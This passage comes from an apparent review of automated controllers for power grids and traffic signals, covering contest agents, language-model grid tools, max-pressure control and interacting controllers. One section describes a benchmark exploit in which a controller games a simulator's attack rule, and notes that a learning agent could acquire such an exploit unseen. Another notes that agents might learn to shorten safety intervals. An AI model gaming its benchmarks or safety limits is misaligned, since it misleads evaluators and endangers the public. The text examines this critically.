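5. **Pick and combine.** It takes the candidate with the lowest cost and adds the best actions from other regions as long as each one lowers the cost further.

The main part of that cost is a number for each simulated state:

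200 × (sum of squared overloads, each weighted from 1 to 4) − (sum of squared spare capacities)

The weight on an overload grows as the line gets closer to tripping. A newly overloaded line at a loading of 1.1 adds 200 × 0.1², or 2, to the score, and the same line adds 8 when it is about to trip. A line at 0.7 subtracts 0.3², or 0.09. One small overload therefore outweighs the spare capacity on 22 such lines, so the controller compares spare capacity mainly when no line is overloaded. The controller scores each candidate by the worse of its two simulated states, plus small penalties for curtailment and redispatch.

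Some dangers take more than ten minutes to appear, so the controller has safeguards that look further ahead. When a line is due for a planned outage within the hour, the controller simulates what would happen if that line were lost now. If the result is severe, it rearranges a substation in advance, preferably in a way that survived the same outage in past simulations. During an overload, it extends the simulation to 40 minutes and replaces the chosen action if an alternative keeps the grid running longer. It also keeps some generators above their minimum output so that they can be turned down later.

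In the contest's final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 weeks without a blackout. With a sample of that size, the success rate is uncertain by a few percentage points either way. The controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest in 10.2 seconds, which is fast enough when a new decision is due every five minutes. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also ran 764 weeks on their own computers, removing one component at a time.

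| Controller | Weeks completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without the 40-minute check | 688 |
| Without preparation for planned outages | 689 |
| Without the optimisation program in step 3 | 682 |
| Without OptimCVXPY, an older optimiser it also uses | 631 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |

On its own, OptimCVXPY did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it requested changes that generators could not deliver. But the full controller completed fewer weeks without it than without any other part, because the controller applied OptimCVXPY's proposals only after a simulation had confirmed them. During the contest, the way the platform ran the code unintentionally kept the sensitivity factors at their values for the starting topology, even after the controller changed the topology. The controller still completed 91 per cent of the weeks, presumably because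 the full simulation caught most of the resulting bad proposals.

None of the learned models measurably improved the controller. A model that suggested extra candidates brought no detectable gain, one that ranked candidates by their long-term value only matched the hand-written cost function, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Classifiers trained to predict which candidates would survive the next few hours did only slightly better than chance. The finding is limited to the models the team tried, but it weakens the assumption that a capable grid agent must be learned. A controller built from explicit rules and simulations is also easier to check, since an engineer can rerun any decision from the same inputs and get the same answer.

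### The benchmark exploit

One component of the controller works only because of a quirk in the contest's rules. When an attack on a region is due, the simulator cancels it if any of the region's vulnerable lines is already out of service. The simulator does not then reset the countdown, so each further attempt uses up another of the attacks planned for that week until none are left.

The controller uses this by keeping one vulnerable line disconnected in each of the three regions. The team chose these lines in advance because disconnecting them strained the grid least. Whenever predicted loadings are at or below 0.95, the controller disconnects any of the three that are connected, and it avoids reconnecting them while the grid has no overload. It does not simulate the disconnection first, so it may disconnect a line when doing so is unsafe.

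In the 764 local weeks, the simulator carried out 62 attacks against the full controller, or about one every twelve weeks. When the team stopped the controller from opening the three lines, the number rose to 2,378, or about three a week. Completed weeks fell from 706 to 679, because the controller failed in 60 weeks that it had previously completed and completed 33 in which it had previously failed. Most of its success therefore did not depend on the exploit, although the final result of 189 weeks includes it.

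The same rule distorts the results of simpler policies. A policy that only reconnected lines after attacks completed 92 weeks, compared with 152 for doing nothing, because each repair exposed the region to attack again. The reconnection policy suffered 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for doing nothing. Real operators restore failed lines as soon as they safely can.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe the exploit openly and warn that it would backfire against a real adversary. An attacker who could choose another target would find a grid that had already lost some of its redundancy, much like the three-bus network after the agent opened the A–B line. Taking a line out of service does not prevent storms or equipment faults either. Here people found the loophole and wrote it into the code, where anyone can see it. A reinforcement-learning agent trained in the same simulator could learn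 the same exploit without anyone intending it, and a reviewer would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

### Batteries, inverters and voltage

A transmission grid has few enough controls for one program to handle them all. But local networks connect thousands of home batteries, car chargers and the inverters that convert power from solar panels and batteries to alternating current. A central controller for these networks would need an up-to-date model of every street and a fast, reliable link to every device. Researchers therefore study multi-agent control, in which each device or group of devices has its own agent.

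Such an agent works mainly from local observation. On a sunny afternoon, solar panels raise the voltage along a street, and the effect is usually largest at the far end. An inverter there can measure the high voltage and absorb reactive power or reduce its output. But the inverters near the transformer measure a normal voltage and do nothing, even though they could help, so the same households may lose output every sunny day.

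Shared training is one way to make the agents cooperate. During training in a simulator, a neural network called a critic receives measurements from the whole street and scores the agents' joint behaviour. Each agent learns from those scores but bases its own actions only on local measurements, so after training the agents run without the critic or a central controller. An inverter near the transformer can learn to absorb some reactive power on sunny afternoons even when its own voltage looks normal. This works as long as the real street resembles the simulated one, but new solar panels or a changed connection can make the two differ.

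Agents can also negotiate while they operate. Suppose two batteries each want to charge at 300 kilowatts through a transformer that can carry 400. A coordinator announces a price for using the transformer and raises it until total demand falls to 400 kilowatts. If the first battery cuts its demand by 10 kilowatts for every cent and the second, whose owner is in less of a hurry, cuts its demand by 30, the price settles at 5 cents, with the first battery charging at 250 kilowatts and the second at 150. Neither owner has to reveal when they need the energy, but the method depends on messages arriving and on agents responding to the price as expected.

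RTE uses zonal controllers, a compromise between one central controller and thousands of separate ones. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes a controller that manages about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kilovolt network. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from new measurements. It acts on a scale of seconds, slower than the relays, which react in milliseconds, and faster than the control centre, which sets the controller's targets minutes to days ahead. According to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026), the system curtails renewable generation automatically, so that local grids can connect more wind and solar with less new construction. RTE also tested its congestion management during Ringo, an experiment with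 large batteries.

### Language models that run grid simulations

Language models do grid calculations poorly without tools. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) tested this in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* on 519 tasks from eight sets of benchmarks, such as finding which single outage would overload a line. They gave credit for the working as well as the answer, and replayed each agent's calculations to confirm that it had studied the right grid. The best model without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 41 per cent. No model without tools produced verifiable work on a network of more than 39 buses (connection points).

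Agents that could run power-flow software scored between 85 and 99.9 per cent. The developers' own product scored highest, but a general coding agent, Codex CLI, reached 99.4 per cent, so the advantage comes mostly from access to a solver. Each task was a single study on a network of up to 9,241 buses, whereas engineers at a network company link many studies together, on models that can have tens of thousands of buses.

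GridMind is a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that carries out requests typed by an engineer, such as to raise demand at one bus to 50 MW and find the most dangerous outages (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). A planning agent splits the request into steps and passes them to two specialist agents. The first calls a solver that finds the cheapest safe output for each generator, and the second simulates the loss of each component in turn. The software checks that every calculation has reached a valid solution and stores the results in fixed fields, from which the language model takes the numbers for its reply. In the team's tests, every language model solved the standard 118-bus case every time.

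These safeguards cover the numbers GridMind reports, but not how its language model ranks outages by severity. The model may have to weigh two moderately overloaded lines against one low voltage, and it can get the order wrong even when every figure is correct. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a similarly named system that assesses new grid connections, checks the finished reply against the solver's results. This check can also catch an invented number but not a poor judgement. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents the prototype as a partner for operators rather than a replacement.

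RTE has published software that gives language models access to pypowsybl, a simulation tool its engineers use. The interface follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) lists 34 tools that let an agent load a network, change it, run an N-1 analysis and draw diagrams. The server stores the modified network between calls so that an agent doesn't open a line and then unknowingly analyse the original network.

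A full N-1 analysis produces more results than a language model can read at once, so the server filters and summarises them first. Picault and Goubet want every summary to be traceable to the underlying data. They also want to limit tools by role, so that someone in grid operation could not use planners' tools for altering the network's structure. In early tests on RTE's full-size grids, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 study, but Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it succeeds. They want a person to approve the plan and any critical action.

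### What runs in control rooms in late 2026

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, has given an agent the clearest authority to act alone. Its Optimizer Autopilot predicts how much balancing energy Switzerland will soon need, picks the cheapest offers from power plants and other suppliers, and activates them automatically. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the company put it into live operation between January and May 2025. Operators regularly check the results but do not approve each activation, so the agent works in autonomous mode.

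At first the agent only made recommendations, and hardly anyone used it. Operators doubted that a machine could improve on their decades of experience, and using the tool took time they did not have on busy days. Swissgrid brought in interns to help run it in the control centre. The workload problem disappeared once the agent could carry out its own recommendations. Steiner's article is a company blog post with no figures for savings or mistakes, so it shows that the agent is running but not how well it performs.

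RTE's zonal controller also acts without approval for each step, within one area and towards targets from the control centre. Agents that propose topology actions still only advise operators. TenneT's GridOptions, which began with nine substations on the Dutch 110 kilovolt grid, is the best documented of these. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, it uses the DC approximation to calculate flows for every permitted topology, then builds plans for the whole of the next day. It favours plans with little switching and selects 20 to 30 dissimilar ones to be checked with the full AC equations. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

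In its first deployment, however, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, recalculated each day for the new forecast and revised about once a month. It did not provide a new set each day because the calculations took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. LF Energy (2026) reports that by April 2026 TenneT counted topology optimisation based on machine learning among its measures against congestion.

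NESO found that 13 network companies in Europe, Asia and the United States were at least partly using topology tools, mostly to plan hours or a day ahead. The tools were not integrated with the systems that operators use to monitor and switch the grid, so support staff usually ran the simulations and advised the operators. One North American tool had saved $100 million in congestion costs. For Britain, NESO estimates that routinely combining two or three switching actions could save up to about £75 million a year. It also warns that an operator who carries out only part of such a combination may get no benefit or make matters worse.

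Language-model agents are in daily use in California, where they review requests to take power plants and lines out of service for maintenance. CAISO's earlier *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* described the project as a pilot that would have to meet performance targets. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night the agents now examine more than 500 requests for the following day in under eight minutes, and that another agent watches critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, gives figures for its speed but not for how many dangerous requests it misses. Other tools are at an earlier stage, including two language-model assistants, one for alarms and one for grid studies, that the US research institute EPRI presented in its *View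 from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026).

Swissgrid's agent and the topology tools probably differ in authority more because of the decisions they handle than because of their software. Activating balancing energy is frequent and routine, and its effect appears in the measured imbalance within minutes. A switching action can look successful for hours while leaving the grid one failure away from a cascade. NESO's review recommends a basic topology tool for Britain by March 2028, along with a support team to help the control room use it, with the complete version expected in 2036.

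## How software agents run traffic signals and reroute vehicles

Road authorities let software change signal timings without an operator's approval decades before Swissgrid did the same with balancing energy. The best-known adaptive systems, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Sydney, both date from around 1980. SCOOT uses detectors well upstream of each stop line to predict when vehicles will arrive, then adjusts splits, offsets and cycle lengths by a few seconds at a time. SCATS uses detectors at the stop line to estimate how much of each green period traffic used, then adjusts the next cycle to match. Both act alone within bounds that engineers set, which puts them at level 2 of the four-level scale. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, note that such systems work well under the conditions their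 designers planned for, but less well when demand differs, for example after a crash.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control gives green to the phase that moves the most traffic from long queues towards short ones. It needs no demand forecast or central computer. Pravin Varaiya described it for traffic signals in 2013, and *Blue Phase* (2018) traces the idea to an earlier method for routing data packets through communication networks.

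At regular intervals, the controller calculates a pressure for every movement from an incoming road l to an outgoing road m:

pressure(l, m) = s(l, m) × [x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) × x(m, p)]

Here x(l, m) is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement, and s(l, m) is the rate at which they can cross on green. The sum covers the queues at the far end of road m, each weighted by r(m, p), the share of vehicles on m that continue to road p. A phase's pressure is the total for its movements, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light.

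Suppose a junction has two phases, and each movement can discharge 30 vehicles a minute.

| Phase | Movement | Waiting here | Waiting downstream (weighted) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northbound | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| A | Southbound | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | Eastbound | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| B | Westbound | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The figure of 15 comes from the next junction to the north, where 16 vehicles are waiting to go straight on and 11 to turn left. There, 80 per cent of arriving vehicles go straight on and the rest turn left, so the weighted queue is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 11 = 15. Phase A has a pressure of 30 × (3 + 6) = 270 and phase B has 30 × (8 + 4) = 360. Phase B gets the green even though phase A has 28 vehicles waiting and phase B only 15, because most of the northbound cars would join another queue. If the north–south road had two lanes each way and could discharge 60 vehicles a minute, phase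 A's pressure would be 540 and it would get the green.

The rule's main attraction is a theorem. *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) calls a level of demand feasible if some division of green time at each junction could cope with it. Max-pressure control keeps queues bounded under any feasible demand with a little capacity to spare, without knowing that demand in advance. Liu and Gayah (2022), in *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay*, call this property maximum stability. *C-MP* (2024), which extends the method to coordinate neighbouring signals, gives the condition that a proof has to establish:

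expected change in |X|² over one interval ≤ k − ε|X|

|X| is the size of the queues across the network, |X|² is the sum of their squares, and k and ε are positive constants. Once |X| exceeds k/ε, the sum of squares tends to fall. If the inequality is added up over many intervals, the changes on the left cancel except for the first and last values, which leaves a long-run average queue of at most k/ε. With k = 5,000 and ε = 10, for example, the average could not exceed 500 vehicles. Max-pressure control meets the condition because most of the change in |X|² comes from each queue's length multiplied by its growth, and choosing the highest pressure makes that total as small as possible.

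Such a bound can still be far higher than drivers would accept, and the standard proof relies on conditions that streets rarely meet. It assumes steady average demand, fixed routes, known turning shares and an accurate count for every movement. It also assumes that roads can hold any number of vehicles, but a real queue can fill its road and block the junction behind it. The basic model ignores the time lost when signals change. If every green lasted 10 seconds and every change took 5, no one would have a green for a third of the time. The theorem also doesn't limit how long an individual driver waits, since a queue of one car on a side street stays bounded even if that car waits for an hour. The version by Liu and Gayah measures delay instead of counting vehicles.

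### One learning agent per junction

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed formula with a rule learned in a simulator. Usually each junction has its own agent, and Pei and colleagues built nine for a three-by-three grid with block lengths taken from central Athens. Every second, each agent receives 79 numbers. Sixty-four describe traffic on its approaches, including queues, speeds and the distance to the nearest vehicles. The other 15 give the current phase, the time since the last change and whether a change is in progress, at the agent's own junction and its four neighbours. The agent then picks one of eight phases, none of which contains conflicting movements.

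The reward for each junction is a weighted average speed minus a weighted queue length. During training, all nine agents receive the sum of the nine rewards, so clearing one junction by congesting the next does not improve the score. They also share one neural network, which learns from all nine junctions. After training, each agent runs its own copy of the network and uses only its own observations.

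Pei and colleagues first trained the signal agents on one evenly spread demand pattern. They then trained a second network to generate difficult traffic. Every ten minutes, it mixed eight demand patterns in the proportions predicted to cause the most waiting, and the team retrained the agents on those mixtures. Across nine test patterns, the worst average queue fell from 105 vehicles to 51, and the lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 metres per second. On a pattern based on the American city of Sioux Falls, which was not used to train either version, the average queue fell from 66 vehicles to 38.

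The only baseline was the original set of agents, which had trained on one demand pattern, so greater variety or extra training could explain much of the gain. A comparison with agents retrained on random mixtures would show whether picking the worst cases helped. The study also did not test whether either version beats max-pressure control, or even a good timetable.

Huang, Chen and colleagues did include both baselines in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026). They simulated five consecutive junctions on a main road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Their agents keep the phases in a fixed order and control only the length of the next green, which can stay the same as in the previous cycle or change by 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds in either direction. Small changes suit steady traffic, and large ones suit a sudden queue. A version with evenly spaced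 steps of up to 8 seconds did worse than the fixed timetable during off-peak hours.

The team also varied the share of vehicles making each turn between training runs. If the shares never change, queues build up the same way every time, and an agent can score well by memorising a timetable. All the agents trained only on peak-hour traffic, so the off-peak results show how well they handle unfamiliar conditions.

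| Controller | Average travel time, peak | Average travel time, off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 384 s | 129 s |
| Max-pressure | 266 s | 127 s |
| Learned, constant turning shares | 250 s | 130 s |
| Learned, varied turning shares | 231 s | 124 s |

The two learned controllers in the table also observe the neighbouring junctions. The one trained on constant shares did worse than both baselines off-peak. The one trained on varied shares beat max-pressure by 13 per cent at peak but by less than 2 per cent off-peak. Like the inverter agents described earlier, these agents trained with a critic that observed the whole network. Without it, the peak travel time rose to 298 seconds, longer than under max-pressure.

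These results cover only four-wheeled vehicles on one road, although scooters are very common in Taiwan. At peak, the reported average waiting time under max-pressure is longer than the average travel time, so the two measures presumably cover different vehicles.

### Rules that engineers can read

A neural network that controls traffic signals is hard to inspect and may not work outside the city it was trained for. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers trained on simulated Manhattan traffic on a Los Angeles network. Average travel times were 2 to 52 per cent longer, depending on the controller, and two controllers could not run there because the junctions had different sets of signal phases.

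As a remedy, the team distils each neural controller into a short formula that scores the phases. A language model proposes formulas, and a review step rejects any that don't run or that violate basic principles, for example by giving a phase a lower score when more traffic is waiting for it. The program then adds a constant for each phase at each junction, chosen to make the formula agree with the neural controller as often as possible. Finally, it ranks the formulas by agreement and simulated travel time, and the language model revises them.

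A formula derived from a neural controller for one junction in Hangzhou favours signal phases with high total pressure or one especially congested direction, and gives a small bonus to the phase that is already green. Average travel time was 84 seconds with the formula, 86 with the neural controller and 104 with max-pressure. Formulas derived from another controller, FRAP, needed about 80 arithmetic operations per decision, while FRAP itself needed nearly 184,000.

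Results varied with the controller that the formula imitated. Over 35 combinations of road network and traffic, formulas based on FRAP cut travel time by an average of 12 per cent, while those based on the original EcoLight lengthened it by 18 per cent. Yet the EcoLight formulas had agreed with EcoLight on 84 per cent of decisions, the highest rate for any controller. When the team selected formulas for agreement alone, travel times were 14 per cent longer than under the neural controllers. A few wrong decisions can evidently add more travel time than many right ones save, so high agreement is weak evidence that a simplified controller is as good as the one it copies.

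*SignalClaw* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write traffic-signal rules without a neural controller to copy. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote eight candidate rules with explanations, and a simulator tested them on a grid of 16 junctions. The program then turned the results into written advice for the next round, such as to concentrate on long queues. The language-model calls for the whole project cost about $15 to $20.

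One of the best rules gives an incoming lane a score of twice the number of waiting vehicles if there are five or fewer. If there are more, the score is their number multiplied by the average distance between vehicles. An engineer can quickly spot the odd jump this creates, from 10 to 42 when a sixth vehicle stops and vehicles are 7 metres apart. They can change the threshold by editing one line, whereas a neural network would need retraining.

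In six scenarios with ordinary traffic, the evolved rules produced average delays of 7.8 to 9.2 seconds, compared with 7.9 to 9.4 for a small neural controller and 12.5 to 14.8 for max-pressure. The evolved rules, which people can read, therefore performed about as well as the neural controller in these tests, although all the tests used the same simulated grid.

SignalClaw follows a hand-written order of priority, with emergency vehicles first, and uses a separate evolved rule for each kind of event. Ambulances were delayed by an average of 15 seconds in one scenario and 11 in another, compared with 42 and 72 under max-pressure, which could not distinguish ambulances from cars. But when Lei and colleagues gave max-pressure the same ambulance detector and a simple rule to switch immediately to the ambulance's phase, the delay fell to less than a second.

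Lei and colleagues object that this simple instruction slowed everyone else, with average delays of 14.8 and 17.2 seconds compared with 11.5 and 12.3 for SignalClaw. But most of that gap existed without the instruction. Max-pressure alone had average delays of 14.2 and 15.1 seconds in the same scenarios, so the instruction added only 0.6 and 2.1 seconds. Combining evolved rules for ordinary traffic with the simple instruction for ambulances might well have beaten both systems, but the team did not test this. The simulator also detected ambulances perfectly, which real sensors will not do.

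### Language models in the control loop

SignalClaw's language model writes rules in advance and is not used while the signals are running. Lei and colleagues chose this design because each call to the model took one to three seconds and could give different answers to the same input. Other researchers have let a language model choose the signal phases directly. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 transport systems built around language models and similar models, released up to 3 August 2026. Four of them dealt with signal control or public operations, and two of those four, including LLMLight, chose phases in response to simulated traffic.

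The review found no evidence that such agents control signals better than specialist methods. None of the four studies measured the language model's contribution separately, and none took place on a real street. It is therefore still unknown whether a current model could do better in a fair test. Sabir and colleagues see more support for using language models to interpret incidents, explain decisions and suggest strategies, while verified controllers still handle timing and safety.

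Some recent designs divide the work between a language model and other software. In *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a written emergency instruction into numerical priorities, and a separate learned controller uses them to choose signal phases at simulated junctions modelled on Kolkata. In *Autonomous Traffic Signal Optimization Using Digital Twin and Agentic AI* (Jan, Syed and colleagues, 2026), software tests signal timings in a simulation before applying them, and the language model only explains the choice to operators. Average waits fell from 60 seconds under a fixed timetable to 49 seconds. However, the test used an invented network of 12 junctions, and the paper gives no measure of how much the results varied.

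### What the agent may not change

Traffic engineers withhold some settings from every agent, whatever its method. The most important are the list of movements that may have green together and the length of the change interval. Pei and colleagues fixed the interval at 5 seconds, and Huang and colleagues also fixed both the yellow and the all-red periods. Common engineering formulas show where such a number comes from:

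yellow = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

all-red = (junction width + vehicle length) ÷ speed

If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the yellow must last 1 + 13.9 ÷ 6 = 3.3 seconds. If the junction is 20 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, the all-red must last 25 ÷ 13.9 = 1.8 seconds. The total is about 5 seconds, regardless of congestion. An agent trained to improve flow might learn to shorten this interval, because collisions could be too rare in its training data to outweigh the gain, or absent from the simulator.

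The agent should therefore request a phase and leave the controller at the junction to make the change. The list of phases contains no conflicting greens, so even a badly trained agent cannot request them, and a separate conflict monitor guards against equipment faults. Pedestrians need the same protection, because none of the queue counts above includes anyone on foot, and a person walking at 1.2 metres per second takes about 12 seconds to cross a 14-metre road.

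Engineers also set minimum and maximum green times, and should cap the wait on every approach so that a lone car on a side street gets a green light. Within these limits, a poor agent can still cause long queues or delay an ambulance, but it cannot send two streams of traffic into each other.

### Guidance, tolls and navigation apps

An agent can also influence which routes drivers choose, through roadside signs, prices or navigation apps.

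Suppose 3,000 drivers an hour want to cross a city. The ring road takes 30 minutes however many use it. The road through the centre takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 vehicles an hour. If each driver picks the fastest route, 2,000 an hour will end up on the central road, and both routes will take 30 minutes. If only 1,000 used the central road, they would need 20 minutes and everyone else would still need 30, so the average would fall to under 27 minutes without slowing anyone down.

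A navigation app that gives each driver the fastest available route leads to the first outcome. A toll can produce the second if it equals the value of the delay that one more driver imposes on the others. Here, that delay is a hundredth of a minute for each of 1,000 drivers, or 10 minutes in total. If drivers value a minute at 20 cents, the toll should be €2. Drivers who pay it save 10 minutes, also worth €2, so they are no better off than before. The gain is the €2,000 an hour the toll collects, and drivers benefit only if the city spends it on something they want. Some American express lanes already change their tolls every few minutes, up to a set maximum. They are one of the clearest examples of software influencing route choice without an operator approving each step.

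Signs are cheaper but less precise because, as with published travel-time forecasts, the result depends on how many drivers respond. If 2,000 vehicles pass a sign each hour and 300 need to divert, a response from one driver in ten moves only 200. If half respond, 1,000 divert and the jam moves to the other route. Correcting the message afterwards can make traffic swing between the two routes.

An app can give different drivers different routes and so split the traffic more exactly, but the company that runs it has little reason to send a customer on a slower route. A traffic centre can publish closures and roadworks for apps to use, but it can't normally dictate the routes they recommend. Researchers have also extended max-pressure control to influence routes, but *Blue Phase* points out that this gives no guarantee about travel times, which matters because drivers, unlike data packets, mind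 long detours.

### What runs on real streets

The learned and language-model controllers described above have run only in simulators, but max-pressure control has been tested in the field. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) reports that field studies have shown the method to be feasible using travel-time and delay data, but that large or long trials remain scarce. The obstacles include patchy sensors, late measurements and poor compatibility with existing signal practice.

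Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, has controlled traffic signals in Pittsburgh since 2012. The software at each junction times green lights for the groups of vehicles it expects and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. Surtrac shows that signal timing can be planned separately at each junction on real streets, but its best-known performance results come from the team that built it. Similarly, the operator of Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou reported most of that system's widely quoted gains.

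Google's Green Light, the most widespread recent example, works in advisory mode. It uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at a junction and recommends changes to the existing signal plan, such as a better offset between neighbouring signals. City engineers decide whether to apply them. Applying a change can take as little as five minutes and requires no new equipment. According to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), the system was live in 18 cities by May 2025 and covered 114 junctions in Boston.

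Google claimed that early results from 12 cities showed a potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions. Popular Science noted at the time that the company had published no official numbers. "Up to" describes the best cases, so we can't tell from the claim how an average junction fared. Seattle tried the system at five junctions, and a spokesperson for its transport department told Scientific American (*Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*) that the city had seen positive results. This account does not come from the vendor, but it is a spokesperson's statement rather than an evaluation.

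Simple before-and-after comparisons would tend to overstate the system's benefits. Engineers naturally start with junctions that are performing badly, and some of those would have improved anyway as roadworks ended or traffic shifted. A shorter queue at one junction may also mean a longer one at the next. A fair test would retime junctions in random order, compare them with those not yet retimed, and measure traffic on the surrounding streets with detectors that Google does not run. Vancouver could run such a test during its pilot. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, the pilot began on 17 July 2026 and continues to the end of 2027, at no cost to the city.

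## What happens when many controllers act at once

Most of the tests described so far covered one controller or a small team of agents trained together. A real grid or city contains thousands of devices from different manufacturers, and many of them respond to the same frequency, price or traffic jam within seconds of each other. Their corrections add up, so together they can do harm even when each device responds correctly.

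### Six controllers and one error

Suppose part of a grid is 100 MW short of power, and a controller adds 40 per cent of whatever shortfall it measures. The shortfall falls to 60 MW, then 36, then 22. If N such controllers measure the same shortfall and act at the same moment, each correcting a fraction k of it, then

next error = (1 − N × k) × present error

| Controllers (k = 0.4) | Multiplier | Shortfall after one, two and three steps |
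|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 60, 36, 22 MW |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20, 4, 1 MW |
| 4 | −0.6 | −60, 36, −22 MW |
| 5 | −1.0 | −100, 100, −100 MW |
| 6 | −1.4 | −140, 196, −274 MW |

If N controllers see the same power shortfall and each corrects a fraction k of it at the same time, the shortfall is multiplied by 1 − N × k each round. A negative result means a surplus. The error shrinks only while N × k stays below 2. When k is 0.4, two controllers settle faster than one, and four settle as quickly as one, so a pilot project with a few devices would look like a success.

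Lowering each controller's gain solves the problem if someone knows how many controllers there are. With k = 0.067, six controllers together have the same effect as one with a gain of 0.4. But if five of them go offline, the remaining one corrects only about 7 per cent of the error at each step, and if the fleet grows to 30, the error swings back and forth without shrinking.

Staggering works even better in theory. If the six controllers act in turn at the original gain, and each takes a fresh measurement first, the shortfall drops to 5 MW after one round. But if they all use a measurement taken before the first one acted, they overshoot by 140 MW, as before.

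A coordinator can instead measure the error once and divide the correction among the controllers. Neighbouring grid areas do something similar with the area control error. If each area's frequency bias is set accurately, only the area that caused the imbalance keeps correcting it.

### Thousands of devices with one threshold

Many protective devices do nothing until a measurement reaches a limit, then switch off completely. Until 2011, German solar installations disconnected when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was a reasonable response to surplus power for a single rooftop system.

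ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) reports about 14,000 MW of German solar capacity with this setting. A consultancy estimated that around 9,000 MW could shut down at once in sunny weather, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi). The reserves of the whole continental grid could cover 3,000 MW, so such a shutdown would have turned a modest surplus of power into a severe shortage within moments.

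The fault was easy to miss because the grid's frequency rarely rises that high. It did pass 50.2 hertz in November 2006, when the continental grid split into three parts, but Germany then had far fewer solar panels. ENTSO-E judged that with the solar capacity of 2012, the same event would have caused a total blackout.

Germany changed the rule for new installations in 2011 and then had to adjust the old ones. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) attributes delays to the number of parties involved, from network companies to inverter manufacturers. Inverters now reduce their output in stages as frequency rises. Clean Energy Wire reports that this has been mandatory across Europe since 2018. If 9,000 MW of solar output fell evenly to zero as frequency rose from 50.2 to 51.5 hertz, each rise of 0.01 hertz would remove about 70 MW.

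In Germany, wind farms, biomass plants and small hydroelectric plants with a total capacity of 27,000 MW would also have shut down if the grid's frequency had fallen to 49.5 hertz. The shutdowns would have worsened the power shortage that made the frequency fall, so about 21,000 plants needed new settings.

### Prices, rebounds and detours

A price change can synchronise devices even if they share no threshold. If 10,000 parked cars all start charging at 7 kilowatts when a cheap night rate begins, demand jumps by 70 MW within seconds. Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to wait for a random time, up to ten minutes by default. The delay slows the rise to 7 MW a minute, but after ten minutes every car is charging and the increase still reaches 70 MW. If the local network can carry only 40 MW, the cars have to take turns or share the available power.

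Switching demand off causes a rebound later. Suppose 100,000 heat pumps each draw 2 kW when running and run a third of the time, so together they average 67 MW. A network company turns them all off for an hour to reduce the evening peak. By the end of the hour most houses have cooled, so nearly all the heat pumps start together and draw up to 200 MW. The company can restart them in batches, but it then needs spare capacity for longer.

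Traffic can rebound too. In the earlier example of two roads across a city, the ring road takes 30 minutes, and the central road takes 10 minutes plus one for every 100 vehicles an hour. With 1,600 vehicles an hour, the central road takes 26 minutes. Three navigation apps each correctly calculate that another 400 would make the two travel times equal, and each sends 400. The central road now carries 2,800 and takes 38 minutes. Each app then moves 800 drivers away, so the central road carries only 400 and takes 14 minutes, which draws drivers back. This is the gain formula with three controllers and k = 1. Even a single app can overshoot if it sends a second group of drivers before the first has reached the road and slowed it down.

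Agents that keep learning while they operate create a slower version of the same problem. For any one agent,

P(next state | state, own action) = Σ P(next state | state, own action, others' actions) × P(others' actions | state)

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do. The last factor changes whenever those agents learn, so past experience becomes a poor guide to what an action will do. Suppose thousands of battery agents retrain each day on the previous night's prices. If power was cheapest at two o'clock, they all charge at two and drive up the price. The next night they all move to three. Developers can avoid this by fixing each agent's policy before deployment, or by updating a small part of the fleet at a time.

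### How Northern Virginia lost 1,500 MW of demand

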